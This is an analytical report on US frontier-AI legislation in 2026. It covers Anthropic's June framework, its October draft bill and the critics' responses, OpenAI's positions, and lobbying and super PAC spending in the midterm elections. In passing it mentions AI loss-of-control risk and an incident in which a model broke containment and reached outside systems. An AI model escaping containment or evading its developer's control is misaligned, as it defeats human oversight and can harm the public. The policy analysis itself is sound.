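Anthropic proposed to cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and SB 53 has no spending test. Both differences would bring more of Anthropic's potential rivals under the rules, as we would expect if Sacks's accusation were true.

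One objection, printed in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), is that the draft bill uses the same computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while today's frontier models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, so the rules would reach far below the frontier. But this leaves out the framework's financial test, which would exempt a startup that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earned $30 million a year and spent $200 million. The lower threshold would mostly add large companies that train mid-sized models. The spending test would add rich laboratories with little revenue. These laboratories are serious competitors, but their models are no less dangerous because they haven't been sold. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may need less computation over time.

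Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months and certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. Penalties would grow with a company's global revenue. Anthropic did not suggest a rate, but a penalty of 0.1 percent would be $65 million for a company with $65 billion in revenue. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

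Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offered a range of options. Under its main proposal, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified, or given too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that released models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to rely on its own judgment of the risk.

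Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Any override should cover only the functions Congress had expressly taken over, and complying with the federal rules should not give a company immunity in state court. Anthropic also wrote that legislators could begin with a lighter way of blocking models and strengthen it later. Taken together, these positions mean that Congress could not override state law while the federal power to block models was still light.

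### The draft bill of October

Politico reported on the draft on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relayed its main terms, which differ from the framework's on most of the disputed points:

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Stands unless federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Gives way on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
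| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, a flawed evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
| Who decides | An agency, perhaps with a court's approval | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal bodies | No restriction proposed | May not suspend a model |
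| Evaluators | Licensing, ratings and random assignment suggested | Must register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them |

The figures for damage and casualties come from SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a developer must plan for. In the draft, they also determine when the government may stop a model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale gives trained biologists real help in making a pathogen, and that its safeguards often fail, but nobody knows of a planned attack. An agency could act under the framework because the risk was significant, but under the draft the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that the catastrophe was imminent, and it might well fail.

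The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in the framework, would not count. Mother Jones pointed out that AI-powered fraud would not count either, although the power to halt a model would be ill-suited to most fraud.

Nathan Calvin of Encode found two further obstacles in the text, according to reactions collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter. The department would have to show in detail why only halting the model would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to the department's findings. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

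Calvin objected most to a clause that, as he read it, would stop states from enforcing a law or court order that suspended a model, even to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. The clause would have mattered almost at once, because eight states were suing OpenAI and asking a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. The draft left liability for damages in place, so a state could perhaps make a developer pay for a disaster but not order it to suspend the model beforehand.

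### Where it was weaker and stronger than the FRONTIER Act

Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, thought Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and gave the company some credit for offering a bill. But he said it was significantly weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency power. Anthropic's draft allowed almost no rulemaking, so a developer could have met its duties with a safety framework as thin as the one Bullock criticised at xAI. The draft would also have required the government to get a judge's order before stopping anything, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce issue an order first and justify it afterwards.

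Some complaints about the draft also apply to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures for damage and casualties and likewise limits emergency action to one department. It also requires the risk to be imminent, which *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines as "present or impending". Either bill might fail to allow an emergency order against the model that helps biologists but has no known attacker.

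The two bills differ more on preemption. The FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether its ban on "new" state duties applies to laws already in force. Anthropic's draft would have preempted state laws in the same three areas, and Mowshowitz wrote that it covered both existing and future laws.

Bullock preferred Anthropic's draft on two points. It made clear that evaluators would work with a developer on a continuing basis, and it gave evaluators better access to information, though he thought the access clause raised problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. But the draft did not require evaluators to hold a government licence, and he warned that this would encourage the evaluator shopping that Anthropic's own framework was meant to prevent.

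### What the critics said and how Anthropic replied

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz thought it might leave the public no safer than having no new law at all. He said he had not yet read the full text and was relying on others who had, but his main argument was about timing and didn't depend on the draft's details. The FRONTIER Act was already a compromise, and the summer's incidents had since strengthened the case for regulation. Democrats also looked likely to win at least the House. He argued that by offering a weaker bill in the last months of a Republican Congress, Anthropic was helping to pass preemption while it was still possible.

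This is the left's version of the capture claim, and the facts support it better here than they did for SB 53. A stronger federal bill existed, and a Congress more likely to pass one was months away. But Congress did not take up the draft, so this was still only an attempt at capture. It was also uncertain whether the next Congress would get a stronger bill past a filibuster and the president.

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, judged the draft by Anthropic's own condition for preemption. He said it was weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than existing state law, including on how quickly companies must report incidents. In that framework, Anthropic had proposed giving companies 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, as California does, while New York's law allows 72 hours.

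Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted with his own objections. Cimino said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for offices that had asked what it might look like as a bill. He said it did not contain everything the company wanted, and he replied to four criticisms.

Cimino said that any federal override of state laws should be narrow and should generally result in stronger policy than the laws it replaced. The draft let states legislate on child protection and whistleblowers, kept ordinary state liability law, and favoured the states where its wording was ambiguous. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The promise on evaluators would correct part of the draft, but the one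 on shutdowns does not clearly answer Calvin, because requiring a developer to be able to shut down a model is different from a court ordering it to do so.

Cimino compared the proposal for blocking models to the rules for urgent workplace dangers, where the government also has to ask a court for an order. Mowshowitz replied that even there a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, since a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to stop the model first and argue in court later. Cimino agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power, but did not say how he would lower it.

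He also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. This is hard to reconcile with press accounts that the draft barred every other federal body from suspending a model. If export controls still applied, the draft would have given Anthropic little protection against another order like the one against Claude Fable 5.

Cimino defended the risk threshold by saying it came from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz answered that the attack on Hugging Face would not trigger anything by that standard, because it had killed nobody and done less than $1 billion of damage. He is right about the power to stop a model. But Cimino said the draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, and if that description is correct, the attack would have triggered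 a report.

That requirement was one of two changes Cimino cited to show that Anthropic had learned from the summer. In June, the company had proposed requiring a report of a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The FRONTIER Act already went further. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that three of the four events that require a report under the act involve no harm. The other change Cimino cited would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Mowshowitz called that a big improvement, though he still considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

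### What Amodei asked for in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei went well beyond the revisions Cimino had promised. He wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily" a "floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This reverses the draft's approach to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for exceptions that Amodei did not list. It also departs from Anthropic's position in September 2025, when the company still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, adds that Amodei meant his principles for state and foreign laws as well as federal ones, which makes them poorly suited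 to preempting state law.

His position on blocking models changed even more. He now proposed letting the government block internal training as well as release, without waiting for an imminent danger. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that exceeded one without adequate safeguards. Amodei suggested CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre, for this role. The model that helps biologists make pathogens would probably fail such a test whether or not anyone was planning an attack. Parekh called the result something close to a licence to train, which recalls the licence Altman requested in 2023.

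Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. The draft addresses the same concern by requiring a judge, whereas his process would let an agency act on its own authority. Courts could still review the agency's decisions, and much would depend on whether a developer had to stop while it appealed.

Amodei repeated Anthropic's existing position on liability more forcefully. He argued that a developer that fails to take reasonable care should be liable for its share of the resulting harm, even if it complied with AI legislation. This partly answers Erickson's complaint that Amodei had left out product liability. Amodei also rejected the view that liability alone would be enough. In the SB 1047 debate, Anthropic had preferred liability to enforcement before harm occurred, but it now wanted both.

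The essay reverses the draft's positions on state law and imminence, and leaves its position on liability unchanged. But the essay only outlines principles, and a bill based on it could be less strict, as the bill Anthropic wrote from the June framework was.

### How OpenAI came to support binding rules

OpenAI's preference for federal over state law has changed less than its view of what the federal law should contain. The framework it published in 2026 was more substantive than the voluntary partnership it had proposed the year before. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models and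 measure how far AI was improving itself.

Under this plan OpenAI would have accepted binding duties. The state laws differ on points such as audits and reporting deadlines, so how demanding those duties were would depend on which state's version Congress copied. A federal law with the strictest version of each rule would require more of OpenAI than any single state does, while one with the mildest versions would add almost nothing to SB 53.

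The preemption would also have stopped states from improving these rules. If Congress had already enacted OpenAI's plan, California might have lost the power to strengthen SB 53, which the company asked it to do in August.

Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. That call and the company's support for the audits in Illinois are strong evidence that it no longer wanted only voluntary commitments, but it is less clear how much enforcement it wanted. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, in which they called for shared limits on how capable superintelligent systems may become relative to people. The limits would rise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh pointed out that Altman and Brockman gave the government no role and named nobody to enforce the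 limits.

An essay on one subject does not cancel September's call for legislation. But Altman has reversed himself on mandatory rules before, so his support for a specific bill would be better evidence of his position than either statement.

### Fear of the White House and the price of a deal

Several people who disliked Anthropic's draft thought it showed a company afraid of the president. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA noted. Bullock said that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit rulemaking and emergency powers if a president could use them against a company he disliked. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that this fear was shaping Anthropic's policy more than the dangers the company describes. The requirement for a judge could reflect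 that fear or an ordinary concern for due process, which would protect Anthropic's competitors equally, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

The ban on state shutdown orders is much harder to defend. No state had tried to take Anthropic's models off the market, and a single national form for incident reports does not require protecting companies from state courts. This clause favored developers over the public more clearly than anything else in the draft. Anthropic's objection to enforcement before any harm had occurred dates from July 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the enforcer would have been California's attorney general, so its resistance to early intervention did not begin because of Trump.

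The draft contained preemption because of a legislative compromise that did not originate with Anthropic. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a similar exchange in September, which would combine a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

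Compromise is a poorer explanation for why the federal powers are weak. Three Republicans had already sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which contains both the rulemaking and the emergency authority that Anthropic left out. Anthropic may have expected the Senate to demand more concessions, but it made them before bargaining began. It also dropped a licensing requirement for evaluators that would have limited its own choice of evaluator more than it would have troubled a senator worried about startups.

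Amodei's change of position in November doesn't settle whether Anthropic was sincere. It came after the elections, so the company may have been persuaded by its critics or may have wanted to please the incoming majority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan had called for floor preemption on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. The power to block training is better evidence of sincerity, because Amodei could have dropped preemption without offering it, and it could stop Anthropic's own next model. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by endorsing Trahan's rewrite or by publishing a revised bill that lets state courts halt a dangerous model.

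## Lobbying and election money in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI spent record sums on lobbying while promoting their plans for federal law. In the 2026 congressional elections, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president gave money to opposing political groups. The amounts they spent are easier to find out than what the spending achieved.

### What the lobbying reports show

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $13.10 million, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The specialist AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic spent far less. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reported that OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in 2026, and that Anthropic's largest quarter in 2025 was only slightly above $1 million. Neither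 can have spent much more than $4 million in 2025.

Both companies' lobbying spending has grown quickly since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports third-quarter spending of $2.1 million for Anthropic and $1.5 million for OpenAI, bringing their nine-month totals to about $5.6 million and $3.7 million. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

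Nvidia's figures are less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) put Nvidia's spending at $6 million in 2025 and $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, with a 53.5 percent rise in the third quarter to $2.15 million. Those numbers imply about $2.5 million in the first quarter, but UA.News reported that Nvidia had never spent over $2 million in a quarter before July. Nvidia also uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

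A lobbying report lists the subjects a company raised but, as Exame points out, not which side the company took or whether it got what it wanted. OpenAI's third-quarter report, for example, mentions antitrust protection for companies that share information, but not whether OpenAI asked for the protection, opposed it or wanted different wording. Federal reports also leave out most lobbying of state governments, such as OpenAI's letter asking Governor Newsom to accept its other commitments in place of SB 53.

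Anthropic, which had publicly supported several state safety laws, outspent OpenAI, but Meta's 2025 budget alone was at least six times Anthropic's. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, overstated the imbalance when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

### Money promised and money spent

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many super PACs have a sister nonprofit that can keep its donors secret but is not allowed to make elections its main activity.

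The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on FEC filings, lists contributions of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Their $50 million is nearly twice what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the network told the Associated Press that it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt the White House's March framework, according to Common Dreams'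 *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). FEC filings account for $80.8 million. The affiliated nonprofit may hold some of the difference, and some of the promised money never arrived. Greg Brockman decided not to give a second $25 million and told OpenAI's staff that the matter was "so much of a distraction" (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

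Meta set up its own committees to spend money on state elections. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributed this to its concern about a patchwork of state laws. Meta put $45 million into one committee and $20 million into another that works only in California. In July and August 2026 the two committees returned $25 million of that money to Meta, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

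Public First, the main network on the other side, supports stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and again in July (Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026)). Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, though Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC, which can spend it on elections (Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

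Anthropic's donation could increase Public First Action's election spending even though Anthropic's restriction keeps its own money out of elections. Lawyers usually take the tax rules to mean that a nonprofit like Public First Action must spend less than half of its money on elections. The group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Without Anthropic's $40 million, it could have spent just under $20 million on elections. With that money covering its other expenses, it could spend nearly all of the remaining $40 million on elections. It is unclear whether the group did this, and Transformer thought its real limit might be lower.

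| Network | Announced | Confirmed by filings or donors | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million | $80.8 million | At least $54 million |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | $65 million, less $25 million refunded | $1.9 million by June |
| Public First | $80 million | At least $41 million | Over $63 million |

The spending figure for Meta is the least reliable, as it comes from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The other two figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by NDTV Profit, in which Public First's total is self-reported. They add up to $117 million, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. The larger total probably includes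 state races, issue advertisements and running costs.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district where the party's primary would in effect decide the seat. Leading the Future began opposing him in November 2025. He was the only candidate it opposed that cycle, and it spent more against him than it spent on any candidate it supported.

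| Who spent | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through its committee Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Public First, through its committee Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
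| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people in the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |

The first figure comes from Citation Needed and the others from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Stan later put Public First's share at about $15 million. AI groups therefore spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. But Bloomberg's money made the totals nearly equal, with roughly $19 million spent for Bores and $18 million spent against him or for Lasher.

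Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors. The choice to attack Bores over Palantir suggests that the network did not expect Democratic voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. He had started as the favourite. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him, and he had been Hochul's policy director. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance was 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent on the day before the vote. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, and the gap was four points or less in May polls.

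Bores gained ground while the network was attacking him. The attacks may have helped him by making him nationally known and drawing in donors who opposed the industry. But he might have gained more without them, or lost by more without Public First. When both sides spend heavily, their efforts can cancel out, so the result is weak evidence of the effect of either.

Leading the Future spent $8 million without gaining a clear ally. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. The network didn't celebrate the result, and Nathan Calvin of Encode took its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the outcome, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

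The network may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about who won the seat. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and politicians took the result as a warning. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* said there was only weak evidence that Fairshake had swung elections and attributed its influence mostly to marketing. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026.

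If the attack on Bores was meant to deter other legislators, its effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills they decided not to introduce. But the visible evidence suggests it did not deter them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's 2024 AI law, both won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

### The November results

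Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates. When Bloomberg counted, 41 had won and two races were still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it chose safer seats. House incumbents usually win more than 90% of the time, so any group can build an impressive record by supporting them.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used FEC records and independent race ratings to find that, by late October, the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. A candidate in a close race could lose votes by accepting their help.

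The competitive general election on which Leading the Future spent the most was the South Carolina Senate race, and its candidate lost. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The winner, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites. These losses do not show that AI money hurt the candidates, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers and Republicans without such money lost as well.

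Public First's money most plausibly mattered in North Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the group spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her March primary. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her seat mattered more than most to a group interested in AI law. Even here, we can't tell whether the money changed the result without knowing how she would have done otherwise.

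A group can gain from supporting a candidate who would have won anyway, because winners make the laws. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations help people get meetings. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, and told some offices, chosen at random, that these members were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available as those in offices that were not told.

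Lobbying and election spending do not guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How companies influence policy without elections

Kevin Wei and colleagues studied the broader question in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about which outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy and how they did it. The experts were mainly worried about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too much over others. The researchers then counted how many interviews brought up each channel of influence:

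| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials more willing to adopt the industry's views | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are the opinions of a small group, and the number of people who mention a channel doesn't measure how well it works. The study also predates the AI super PACs. Still, it suggests that spending totals can miss some influence, because the channel the experts mentioned most often may cost a company very little. Anthropic's draft bill probably took a few weeks of lawyers' time, and it gave congressional offices a text to start from.

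Research since then has mostly tracked money. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that AI and large technology companies had given $60 million to election groups by the end of March 2026, including $50 million to Leading the Future. The analysis is good evidence of which companies gave money, but it does not measure what they got in return.

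### Whether the safety groups' funders are an interest too

The charge that Anthropic wants regulation to hinder its competitors came up again when the company made its second gift (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026)). On this view, Public First is simply another company's political arm. Critics can point to its supporters' finances. Larsen, who funded one of the groups behind Bores, is an investor in Anthropic, and employees of AI companies gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000 directly.

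The ties also extend to advocacy groups that comment on legislation. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticised both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. He also co-founded and leads Public First, which got half its money from Anthropic.

Anthropic replies that its concern about safety is genuine. When it made the first gift, it said that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". Carson said that Public First Action had also received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google and other developers, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Outsiders can't check this because the group does not publish its list of donors, though doing so could answer much of the criticism.

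The better reply is that Bores and Carson, who benefited from this money, did not defend Anthropic's own draft bill in October. Bores criticised it, and Carson's group had already campaigned against preemption, which the draft contained. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic bought their loyalty, but these are only two cases, and both men may agree with the company on most other questions.

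Donors can also have a financial interest in AI rules without acting improperly. Anthropic's investors would profit from rules that burdened OpenAI or Meta more than Anthropic, and would lose from rules that slowed Anthropic down. The candidates Public First supports mostly want rules that would apply to every large developer, which could help or hurt Anthropic's investors. Leading the Future's donors have a more direct interest, since their companies and investments would face fewer duties if the network succeeded.

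### Which capture claims the money supports

The spending gives little support to the claim that safety rules are meant to shut out small rivals. Most of the industry's money opposed state safety rules. Public First spent heavily to support the sponsor of one such law, the RAISE Act, but that law exempts small developers from its main duties. The spending also doesn't show whether companies control their evaluators, because super PACs pay for election campaigns.

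There is better evidence that companies spend money to keep rules weak. Leading the Future targeted a legislator who had passed a strict bill, and Meta spent directly on the state elections that decide who writes such bills. Neither had to defeat many candidates to make others cautious. Meta's refunds suggest that it came to doubt the value of the effort, or at least its timing.

The spending most clearly supports the claim about preemption, because Leading the Future's declared purpose is to override state laws. The opposing network's position is less absolute than the spending suggests. According to the article that Lieu's office posted, both networks support some safeguards and are not completely opposed even on preemption. However, spending money on a declared aim is ordinary politics, and Congress has not passed the law Leading the Future wants.

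Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the elections that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That threshold helps an industry that wants to block federal requirements, but it also makes it harder for the network to override the state laws its donors dislike.
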